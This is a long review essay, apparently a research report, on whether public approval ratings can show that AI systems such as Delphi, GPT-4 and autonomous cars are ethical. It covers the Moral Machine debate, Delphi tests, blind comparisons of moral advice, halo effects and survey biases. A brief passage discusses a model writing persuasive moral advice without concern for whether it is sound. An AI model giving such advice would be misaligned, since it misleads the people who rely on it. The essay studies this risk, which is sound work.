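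In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Jaques thinks participants in the experiment were asked the wrong kind of question, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone facing a single crash might reasonably save a child over an old man. But if every car followed that rule, old people in a supermarket car park would be in danger whenever a child ran out. A rule that cars should hit jaywalkers first would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

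The car park example probably exaggerates, since cars could nearly always brake, and old people might never notice the rule. The jaywalker example is stronger, because the penalty is out of proportion however rarely it occurs. Jaques adds that a city could put up guardrails or improve the view at crossings so that the choice arises less often, but visitors to the website could only choose who died.

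In their third survey, Bigman and Gray did ask people to choose between policies. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of those surveyed, 89.9% chose the first car. So researchers can ask the public something like Jaques's question, and the answers may differ sharply from what people choose in individual crashes.

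### Does public agreement give permission?

For the philosopher John Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, better questions wouldn't solve the problem. He attributes an argument in four steps to Awad and colleagues:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to happen.
2. Claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that cars programmed with them have the best solutions.
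3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral licence for the preferences.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people accordingly.

Harris thinks every step fails. The third step matters most for approval ratings because it turns a fact about what people accept into a claim about what is right. Lazar and Klein similarly argue that a human driver, after a fatal crash, couldn't justify having hit one person instead of another just by saying that most people would have preferred it.

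Awad and colleagues can reply that they never took this step. They wrote that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that their data were not the final word even on what those preferences are. They noted that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had prohibited distinctions by age, and they did not tell Germany to change its rule. They warned only that a government which gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. They argued for measuring preferences because people won't buy or tolerate cars whose behaviour appals them, and public opinion is the right thing to measure if the aim is public acceptance.

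But Awad and colleagues also described machine ethics as an opportunity to decide "as a community" what is right or wrong and to make machines follow those preferences. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that three of them later helped propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions that would aggregate people's opinions where there were no agreed principles. Harris may have misread the experiment, but some of the people behind it did want to use preferences in roughly the way he feared.

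Paulo and colleagues defend the use of public opinion against Harris, who emphasises that majorities can be wrong. Philosophers can be wrong too, and experiments have found that the order and framing of cases affect professional philosophers' moral judgements as well. Harris also objects that the experiment ignores the law on killing innocent people, but laws can change, and in a democracy what people want is one legitimate reason to change them. These replies show that ethicists shouldn't ignore what the public thinks, but not that public agreement makes a rule permissible, which the third step requires.

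### Marking a machine against the crowd

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring systems on it. LaCroix describes several proposals to use moral dilemmas as benchmarks for ethical behaviour. With the Moral Machine data, a car would score well if its choices matched those of most visitors. LaCroix objects that this would measure how closely the car agrees with people's opinions, not how ethical it is.

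He also thinks these proposals misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a paper about abortion. Philosophers compare pairs of such cases. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. The same number die in both cases, so philosophers try to work out what else explains the difference. At best they learn that a certain principle would explain certain intuitions, which doesn't show that those intuitions are correct.

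LaCroix considers the reply that if there are no objective moral facts, social acceptability may be the closest measurable thing to ethics, which would make the Moral Machine data the right benchmark. He accepts this, but says that researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. A manufacturer could then advertise a car as "ethical" after showing only that its choices match survey responses.

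LaCroix goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answers, at least if this includes all the Moral Machine's scenarios. Some of them are hardly dilemmas. If a car killed five people to save five cats, or killed the larger of two otherwise identical groups for no reason, almost any ethical theory would count that as a mistake. Such cases could reveal a badly faulty system, but not which of two cars is more ethical if both get them right.

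Researchers have since given language models the same kind of scenario and compared the models' choices with people's. A close match would show that a model reproduces the preferences of the website's visitors. If the model favoured executives over homeless people, as the visitors did, it would score higher for sharing a bias that the visitors themselves rejected. Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements, raises the same problem.

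### Screening the preferences first

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a way to learn from public preferences without simply obeying them. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

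Policymakers would first discard preferences that depend on framing or passing moods, or that reflect prejudice. Then they would compare the rest with the main ethical theories and with existing guidelines. A preference that most reasonable theories reject gets no weight, however popular it is, while one that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. Public opinion matters most where reasonable theories disagree.

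Savulescu and colleagues test the preference for sparing women over men against three ethical theories. Kantians object to ranking people by sex. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, and they have no reason to think that a woman's life contains more of it than a man's. Contractualists ask what rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash, and people who didn't know their sex would want an equal chance of being spared. All three theories reject the preference, so policymakers should ignore it.

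Utilitarians and contractualists both favour saving more lives. A strict Kantian might want to toss a coin, so that everybody has the same chance, but few people accept this. In an earlier survey about intensive care, only two of 109 respondents would have tossed a coin between saving one life and saving five.

Age is a harder case. A child usually has more life ahead, which gives utilitarians and perhaps contractualists a reason to save the child, but the German commission prohibits any distinction based on age. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that age might count only when the difference is large.

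This is a better defence of the Moral Machine than saying that it only describes what people think, because it gives the data a role in ethics. It also explains why some popular preferences deserve no weight. Awad and colleagues had already done a little screening by leaving out race and nationality. Bigman and Gray point out that forcing people to choose between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but wouldn't show that anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

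A weakness of the proposal is that the public would have most influence on questions like age, where the theories disagree, and people's answers to those questions depended heavily on how they were asked. Savulescu and colleagues judged the data fairly free of framing effects, partly because visitors gave similar answers whether or not they had read the written descriptions of the scenarios. That comparison tests only one kind of framing, and adding a third option had a much larger effect. Policymakers would need to repeat the survey in several forms before giving the result much weight.

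### Could approval make something right?

All of this assumes that a majority can approve of something wrong, which some relativists would dispute. They hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the beliefs, traditions, practices or feelings of a group. If rightness depends on what a group accepts, a poll of the group might seem to settle what is right.

A relativist would first have to say which group's preferences count, because the people who happened to find a popular website don't form a single moral community. If each country sets its own standard, a car driving from Germany into France might have to change its priorities at the border, which some relativists would accept.

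It is harder to say which of the group's attitudes count. The same visitors favoured executives when they clicked but equality when they set the sliders, so the two responses can't both decide what is right. A relativist could reasonably prefer the answer that people stand by when they think about it, or the commitment to equal treatment in their constitutions and laws. In either case, the clicks would not decide what is right, even on a relativist view.

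Relativists who rely on simple majorities also have to accept an unattractive conclusion. Savulescu and colleagues note that most societies once thought women were subordinate to men. If majority approval makes something right, subordinating women was right at the time, and the first people to object were mistaken. Relativists can avoid this conclusion by counting only the attitudes people would have under better conditions. Rawls described suitable judges as impartial people who know the facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. But if only the approval of such judges makes something right, a poll of ordinary people is just evidence of what those judges would approve, and it is good evidence only if the respondents were similar to them.

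A democrat might say instead that a fair vote gives a community the right to adopt a rule. Lazar and Klein think this requires participation, debate and a willingness to justify one's choices to others, which clicking on pictures doesn't involve. The people at risk would need a say, and minorities would need protection from the majority. Paulo and colleagues, for example, imagine a population that is 70% elderly voting for cars to save the elderly. Even a properly conducted vote gives a rule authority without making it right, so people who lose an election can accept the new law and still think it unjust.

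Approval ratings would still be weak evidence of ethical conduct under any of these views, because they all require people to approve of the conduct itself, and users never see much of it.

### The comparison with approval ratings

The Moral Machine dispute shows that a large sample does little to fix a badly chosen question. The standard error of the age effect was 0.0008, so chance barely affected the estimate. But in Bigman and Gray's first survey, letting people choose equal treatment cut support for saving the young by 74 percentage points. Another 40 million decisions would have made the original estimate more precise without correcting for the missing option, just as more raters can't remove a bias they all share.

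The Moral Machine is better evidence of what people think a car should do than an approval rating is of how a chatbot behaves. Its visitors judged cases knowing who would live and who would die. The car didn't talk to them, so they couldn't mistake charm or fluency for good character.

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged hypothetical crashes rather than a real car, so anyone who wanted to use their answers to call a particular car ethical would first have to record what that car does. An approval rating is a score for a real chatbot, so it is tempting to call the chatbot ethical without recording what it does.

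## What have studies found when people rate an AI's moral judgement?

Researchers have collected both people's ratings and a record of behavior for at least one AI system, Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 to answer moral questions. People who questioned Delphi rated it highly, but researchers who tested it directly found faults that a user could easily have missed.

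### Delphi and its users

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. A user types in a short description of an action, and Delphi returns a brief verdict. A few extra words can change that verdict. For example, Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new examples from the same collection, it gave the correct verdict 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the period.

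A verdict counts as "correct" here if it agrees with people's judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) reports that three crowd workers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, and the majority vote decided the result. Accuracy measured this way is close to an approval rating.

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), Momen, De Visser and colleagues asked participants to question Delphi and decide whether it was morally competent and could be trusted. Delphi appeared either as a humanlike robot or as a web page. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence, perceived morality and trustworthiness. But they complained that Delphi couldn't justify its verdicts and had little intention of relying on such a system in future.

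Giving reasons is part of moral communication, one of Malle and Scheutz's five elements of moral competence. The participants noticed that Delphi did not give reasons but still rated its competence highly. They may have considered justification a minor part of competence, or they may have been rating something simpler, such as how often they agreed with its verdicts.

It is also odd that participants called Delphi trustworthy but did not want its advice. Some may dislike taking moral advice from any machine, however good. Others may have trusted Delphi only on the sort of question they had asked. In either case, the trust score alone would have been misleading about how much they were willing to depend on it.

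If people asked Delphi ordinary questions, we should expect them to rate it highly. If each answer has a 92.8% chance of seeming right and the errors are independent, about 47% of users who ask ten questions would see no mistakes (0.928^10 ≈ 0.47). Users who deliberately looked for mistakes would find more, but they would have to guess where Delphi was weak.

### Testing Delphi directly

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) looked for those weaknesses systematically in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* They adapted questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. Because Delphi's answers were sensitive to wording, they gave it several versions of most statements.

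Delphi's answers were surprisingly coherent. They gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, and they supported every statement that everybody's welfare matters equally but none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues point out that this resembles the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the sort of people who supplied most of the training judgements. A user with the same outlook might therefore rate Delphi highly mainly because its answers match their own views.

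The results were worse when Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on short stories. Sixteen of these described behaviour that was strange but not immoral, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People in earlier research had rated the wrongness of such behaviour at 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 as wrong. It also labelled as wrong all five stories from a well-known study of disgusting but harmless acts, including one about a family who cook and eat their dog after a car kills it. Its questionnaire answers had suggested that it would be more tolerant.

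Delphi gave inconsistent answers about sacrificing one person to save several. Like most people, it approved of diverting the trolley in the trolley problem but not of pushing a man in front of it. However, it had rejected such sacrifices throughout the questionnaire, and it rejected them again in eight other stories.

Small changes in wording also changed Delphi's answers. Fraser and colleagues scored Delphi's acceptance that an action is right if it is a religious tradition at 3.5 out of 10, and its acceptance that an action is right if it accords with the scriptures at 10. A user would have to ask both questions to notice a problem, since either answer looks reasonable by itself.

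These tests have limits. The questionnaires were made for people, and other wordings might have produced different results. Momen and colleagues' participants may also have used a different version of Delphi. People are inconsistent too, although Fraser and colleagues think we should expect more of a system that gives its verdicts to everyone. Current chatbots are far more capable than Delphi and probably wouldn't condemn the action in the ketchup example.

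### What Delphi was answering

Talat and colleagues argue that many of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral judgements at all. Its verdict on someone with a soy allergy drinking soy milk is "It's bad", which is sensible medical advice. Its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee restates a religious rule. The answer to "Should I do my homework?" depends on whether the question is about the pupil's wishes, the pupil's goals or the school's rules. A user who agrees with all these verdicts might well call Delphi wise, but much of that agreement would have nothing to do with ethics.

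Talat and colleagues also object to learning morality from averages. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Galton could check the average by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check an average moral judgement. They point out that prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

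Talat and colleagues think moral views improve through argument, which requires people to be able to challenge a judgement and hear the reasons for it. Momen and colleagues' participants also noticed the lack of justification, but they saw it as a shortcoming in an otherwise good adviser, while Talat and colleagues see it as a reason not to build such an adviser.

Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi has pervasive biases and inconsistencies. They argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and that a system with an imperfect grasp of everyday norms is better than one with none. They present Delphi as only the bottom-up half of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, without the principles that would correct popular opinion. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't support treating Delphi's verdicts as moral guidance. The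 demonstration website warned people not to use them as advice.

### Blind comparisons with people

Researchers at the University of Kent found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. Hiding whether the advice came from a human or an AI removes this bias.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people rated an AI's moral judgement. The experiment was based on Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In a Moral Turing Test, the answers are about right and wrong. A computer could fail by giving better answers than a person would, so Allen and colleagues, who proposed the moral version, suggested a comparative test in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The computer passes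 if it does at least as well as the person.

Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of each test. Their final sample was 286 American adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a university student the other.

At first the participants didn't know a computer was involved. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more morally virtuous, and could say they had no preference. They favoured GPT-4 on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants picked it out more often than they would have by guessing.

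GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test and failed the other one. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted the first result but not the second. They suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better, though they allow for other explanations.

To make the comparison fairer, they collected answers from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course and used only the best ones. They also told GPT-4 to keep its answers under 600 characters, because its first attempts were much longer than the students'. But the students were still beginners writing a few sentences each, and they may not have tried very hard.

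Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent, Appiah, using 50 dilemmas from his column. The Decoder reported that their ratings differed significantly on every quality except how nuanced the advice seemed. In another experiment by the same team, raters compared a GPT model's moral explanations with ones written by ordinary people. They rated the model's explanations as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its judgements more often, although the differences were small.

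The comparison with Appiah is impressive, but he is only one expert, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would compare with ethicists in general. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers, who may want to be surprised or entertained, and GPT-4o did not have that audience. A fairer test of expertise would include many ethicists, all given the same instructions as the model.

The question raters are asked also matters. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Appiah on how useful people found their advice. The raters included online participants and business students at Wharton. People might find advice useful even if it isn't ethical. For example, someone who wants to get out of a promise might find a good excuse more useful than a reminder to keep it.

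Dillion and colleagues' raters judged how correct the advice was, but they had no answer key to check it against, so a high rating means roughly that they agreed with it. On a hard dilemma, an expert might get a lower score because they saw something that most people miss.

### What the raters could judge

In one of Aharoni and colleagues' scenarios, a man who wants money for drugs follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint. The student answered that this is wrong because the man hurt an innocent person, had bad intentions from the start, and robbed somebody hard-working to feed his addiction. GPT-4's answer is that the man violated the victim's right to safety and autonomy by threatening his life, and that spending the money on drugs would cause further harm.

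Both answers condemn the man, a verdict hardly anyone would dispute, so people who preferred GPT-4's answer were choosing a better explanation of the same verdict. They may have had good reasons, since the student claims that the victim was hard-working and that the robbery succeeded, neither of which is in the scenario.

These experiments show that people often find a language model's moral explanations persuasive and well reasoned, even when compared with those of a respected columnist. High ratings are also some evidence of good moral performance, because they make it unlikely that the passages contained mistakes obvious to an ordinary reader. If GPT-4 had defended the armed robbery, for example, its ratings would surely have been lower.

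But participants judged which responder was more virtuous from only a few sentences about someone else's crime. A person who commits armed robbery could have written either passage, and we wouldn't normally call a stranger virtuous just for explaining why robbery is wrong.

Aharoni and colleagues also worry about what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech meant to persuade without concern for whether it is true. If a model can write convincingly about morality whether or not its advice is sound, people may accept harmful advice because it is well put. Their experiment shows that readers would have had difficulty telling whether GPT-4's passages were bullshit in this sense, but it doesn't show that they were.

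People can also prefer a model's advice when its moral judgements differ from their own. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared ratings of 60 situations by two models, one of them GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated but clearly differed in 52 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better.

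A high correlation can hide such gaps because it measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Imagine that people rate a bad, a neutral and a good action at 2, 4 and 6 for morality, while a model rates them at 1, 5 and 7. The correlation is 0.98, yet all the model's ratings differ from people's. Users who saw only the model's explanations would have no reason to suspect a difference.

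### The halo effect

Participants rated GPT-4 higher on virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. GPT-4 may have deserved these ratings, but a halo effect, like the one in the schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates, would produce the same pattern. Psychologists have studied such effects since Edward Thorndike described them in 1920.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people who are led to see a person or an AI as intelligent also see them as moral. They ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 people. In one, 695 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found him or it to be extremely intelligent, and others read that experts had found very low intelligence. Participants then rated how moral they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be.

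Participants expected both Tom, a man, and OmegaAI, an AI, to be more moral when described as intelligent. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in these ratings, after allowing for whether participants had read about Tom or OmegaAI. Participants who read that Tom or OmegaAI was highly moral also expected more intelligence.

This may not be a mistake, because working out what is right takes some intelligence, so a cleverer agent might understand morality better. But it wouldn't necessarily want to do what is right. Myers and Everett refer to the orthogonality thesis from AI safety research, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goals. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, gives the example of a chess computer, which wouldn't start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

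Myers and Everett therefore separated moral understanding from moral motivation in their later studies. They asked three questions about understanding: whether Tom or OmegaAI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. They call this understanding "moral competence", but it doesn't include acting well. Three other questions were about motivation to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those goals are.

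In one of these studies, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI twice, before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased his or its intelligence. The table shows how much the average ratings changed on a seven-point scale, calculated from Myers and Everett's reported coefficients.

| Rating | Change for Tom | Change for OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral understanding | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
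| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The rise in moral understanding is easy to defend, but the rise in moral motivation is much harder to justify, because participants had learned only that Tom or OmegaAI was now better at achieving goals, which could have been bad ones. The rise was also about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom. Greater intelligence made people trust OmegaAI more but hardly changed their trust in Tom, which is striking even though OmegaAI started well behind on trust and so had more room to improve.

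The small fall in perceived danger in the table is weak evidence that people think a more intelligent AI is safer. In one of the pilot studies, participants who read that future AI would be highly intelligent expected it to be more moral and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Researchers who asked only about morality and trust would have missed this worry.

Some of the effect may come from how the questions were asked. Participants who had read only about an agent's intelligence may have felt that the researchers expected them to base their answers on it. They also read about an imaginary AI rather than talking to a real one. The halo might have been weaker if they had seen OmegaAI help or cheat somebody.

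But chatbot users are often in much the same position as these participants. They can see that a chatbot is clever when it fixes their spreadsheet or explains their tax bill, and they usually have no direct evidence of how it treats other people. If a survey asks whether it has integrity, its cleverness may be the most relevant thing they know.

Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training and testing, not to intelligence itself. People who assume that a capable model is a moral one may therefore often be right, but for the wrong reason. They would be wrong about an equally capable model whose developer had skipped the safety training, or one whose safety training somebody had undone.

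The halo effect can't explain everything in the blind comparisons. If Dillion and colleagues' raters had formed one good impression of GPT-4o and applied it to every question, they should also have rated its advice as more nuanced, but the difference on that measure was not significant. They seem to have judged nuance separately from the other qualities, although an effect that is small on every measure could fall short of significance on one of them by chance.

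### Fluency, length and conversational style

GPT-4's passages in the Moral Turing Test were also better written than many students' would be, and they were longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324. Earlier experiments by Google DeepMind found that length and typing errors affect how much people agree with a moral justification. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style.

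Style is probably part of the explanation, but it is hard to separate from substance in these passages. GPT-4's answer about the robbery used more formal language than the student's. Its phrase "personal autonomy" may have impressed some readers just by sounding philosophical, but it also names a real reason why threatening someone is wrong. A longer answer may likewise contain padding or a consideration that the shorter one left out.

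A chatbot's manner in conversation can also affect how people rate its moral judgement. Liew and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, list emotional expression, personal opinions and displays of confidence among the cues that make a language model seem more human. People more readily attribute moral qualities to something that seems to have a mind. Confidence is a particularly bad guide to the quality of moral reasoning, because a chatbot that says a dilemma is difficult and sets out both sides may be reasoning better than one that confidently gives an answer.

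Conversational style may not affect ratings in a simple way, though. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people chatted with a bot and then read a moral dilemma, which for some of them involved life and death. The bot gave a prepared answer that either accepted some harm for a better outcome or refused to cause any harm. Participants then rated the bot's moral agency, capacity for moral emotions and trustworthiness. No single conversational cue seems to have determined the ratings, so a developer probably can't make just any chatbot seem moral by adding a few friendly phrases.

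A better experiment would vary the style and the reasons separately. An editor could rewrite the students' arguments in GPT-4's polished prose and GPT-4's arguments in the students' plainer language, keeping all the passages the same length. If raters still preferred GPT-4's arguments in the plainer language, they would be responding to its reasons. If they preferred whichever passages were polished, Aharoni and colleagues' participants had probably been rewarding good writing.

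## How can the way a study is run raise the ratings?

Besides the passage or chatbot they are rating, participants in a study respond to what the researchers seem to hope for, who is asking, and how the questions are worded. Any of these can raise a rating without any change in how the system behaves.

### Wanting the study to work

Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, noticed how much people will do for a researcher. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how he asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, and they typically replied "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically replied "Where?" Orne's team also gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 sums on each sheet. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In another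 version, people followed instructions on a card to tear up each finished sheet and start the next, and they still went on for hours. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

Orne thought that participants also want the study to succeed. They try to work out what the researcher hopes to find, and many then behave in ways that support it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics". These include rumours about the research, the advert that recruited them, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, if people take the same test before and after a treatment, they will realise that the researcher expects a change.

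Orne believed that participants mostly play the part of a good subject without being aware of it, so they needn't be lying. He tested the effect of these cues with a sensory deprivation experiment in which no one was actually deprived. Two groups each spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, while the other knew they were only there for comparison. On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation, as Orne had predicted.

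Suppose a university laboratory advertises for people to help test a "moral robot". A researcher who obviously helped to build the robot introduces it, the robot answers three moral questions, and participants rate how far they agree that it is ethical. They can easily tell which rating would please the researcher, and some may be generous for that reason. Others may believe the advert because the researcher presumably knows the robot better than they do. In both cases the score rises for reasons unrelated to what the robot did.

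But Orne also suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because participants who notice them may try especially hard to be honest. The advert could therefore lower the robot's ratings instead of raising them, and only an experiment can show which it does and by how much.

### How large are demand effects?

Researchers usually measure a demand effect by creating one deliberately. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) did this with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give more than usual, and told others that they expected people to give less. If the cues in an ordinary study are weaker than these statements, the average without any cues must lie between the two groups' averages.

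Researchers could test the robot in the same way. Suppose participants who hear that the researchers expect higher ratings rate it 5.3 out of 7 on average, and those who hear that the researchers expect lower ratings rate it 4.9. Without any demand effect, its average should be between 4.9 and 5.3.

In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, these statements moved people's choices by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. On a seven-point scale where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be about 0.2 points. In a stronger version, participants were told that they would be doing the researchers a favour, and the average effect was 0.6 standard deviations, or about 0.9 points on the same scale.

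Coles, Wyatt and Frank combined 252 results from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (2025). Telling participants the hypothesis shifted their responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about 0.3 points on the scale above. But the results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89 standard deviations, or from 0.7 points away from the hypothesis to 1.3 points towards it. Researchers therefore can't correct a rating by subtracting the average effect.

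Some large online studies have found no effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. On average, this did not change the results, even when participants could earn money by confirming the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson point out that people taking an online survey never meet the researcher and see only one version of the experiment, so they have fewer clues about what the researcher expects. Some may also not care what the researcher wants, or may do the opposite.

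A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), discusses Gaurav Sood's less reassuring explanation that the participants may not have paid enough attention for the information to affect them. If so, their other answers may also be unreliable.

Inattention can't easily explain a more recent result from *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether participants had taken in the hypothesis. In one experiment, 752 Americans imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will save more animals later, and had to decide whether to quit. Some read that the researchers expected people to be more likely to quit, and others read the opposite. In the first group, 85% gave "more likely to quit" as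 the hypothesis, compared with 32% in the second. But 58% of the first group and 53% of the second chose to quit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three experiments, Woodley and colleagues could rule out average effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

Demand effects are probably small in most anonymous online studies. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them. It is therefore an exaggeration to dismiss every high rating as an attempt to please the researchers.

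There are still two reasons to expect larger effects when people rate a robot's morals. First, Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups. If it had raised both groups' answers by half a point, the difference would have stayed the same, but an approval rating would have been half a point too high. Second, Woodley and colleagues accept that people may be easier to influence on questions where they don't have firm views. Their participants may already have had firm views about generosity, animals and politics, but few people have one about the integrity of a robot they have just met.

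Even so, a demand effect is unlikely to turn a 3 into a 6. It is more likely to create a small difference between two equally good systems. Winichakul and colleagues, in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, imagined an ill-intentioned researcher who pushes participants in opposite directions in two conditions. This pressure never cancelled or reversed a real difference, but when there was no real difference, it sometimes produced a false one in the larger online samples. A very large sample makes this mistake more likely because even a tiny bias becomes statistically significant.

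### Politeness to computers

People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass (1996) found that people also rated a computer's performance higher when they answered questions about it on that computer than when they answered the same questions on another one.

In one experiment, published by Nass, Moon and Carney in 1999, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it. Some answered questions on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher marks than the others did, although they had no obvious reason to be polite to it. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

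Later experiments suggest that people treat computers less politely than they treat one another. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to engage, appease or defer to an interviewer when they thought it was human. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenge the idea that people treat programs and people in much the same way. But people could still be a little polite to computers and much more polite to other people. If so, a study in which human advisers and chatbots each ask for their own ratings would favour the humans.

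A chatbot that ends a conversation by asking "Was I helpful?" is like the computer that asked about itself. Today's chatbots are far more humanlike than a text-based computer of the 1990s, so users may be more polite to them. But people now get so many requests for feedback that they may have stopped being polite when they answer. A developer could test this by randomly choosing whether the chatbot or a separate page asks for the rating.

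### The tendency to agree

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Suppose a user's true opinion of a chatbot is 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the habit of agreeing adds 0.8 to every answer. If all the statements are favourable, such as "This chatbot is honest", the user's average rating is 4.8.

Now suppose the researcher rewrites five items to say the opposite, such as "This chatbot is dishonest". The user's true answer to these is also 4.0, because 4 is the middle of the scale, and the habit of agreeing again raises it to 4.8. The researcher then subtracts each of these answers from 8, so that a high score is favourable, and each 4.8 becomes 3.2. The average of five answers of 4.8 and five of 3.2 is 4.0, the user's true opinion.

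The bias also cancels for other opinions, as long as there are equal numbers of favourable and reversed items. If the true opinion is *x* and the habit of agreeing adds *b*, a favourable item scores *x* + *b*. The true answer to a reversed item is 8 − *x*, so the user gives 8 − *x* + *b*, which the researcher recodes as *x* − *b*. With seven favourable items and three reversed ones, the bias doesn't fully cancel, and the user in the example would average 4.32.

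Mixing favourable and reversed items cancels out people's tendency to agree only if that tendency is equally strong for both. People may be happy to agree that a chatbot is honest but reluctant to agree that it is deceitful. If the bias adds 0.8 to favourable items and only 0.2 to reversed ones, the average is 4.3 instead of 4.0, so some of the inflation remains.

The cancellation also fails near the ends of the scale. A user whose true opinion is 6.5 would answer 7.3 to a favourable item, but the scale stops at 7. The reversed items still come out at 5.7, so the average is 6.35, slightly below the true opinion.

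Reversing an item can also change what it measures, because a chatbot that isn't cruel isn't necessarily kind. A careless user who ticks 6 for everything gets 6 on the favourable items and 2 on the reversed ones. The average is 4, so the researcher will record a neutral opinion that the user may not have had.

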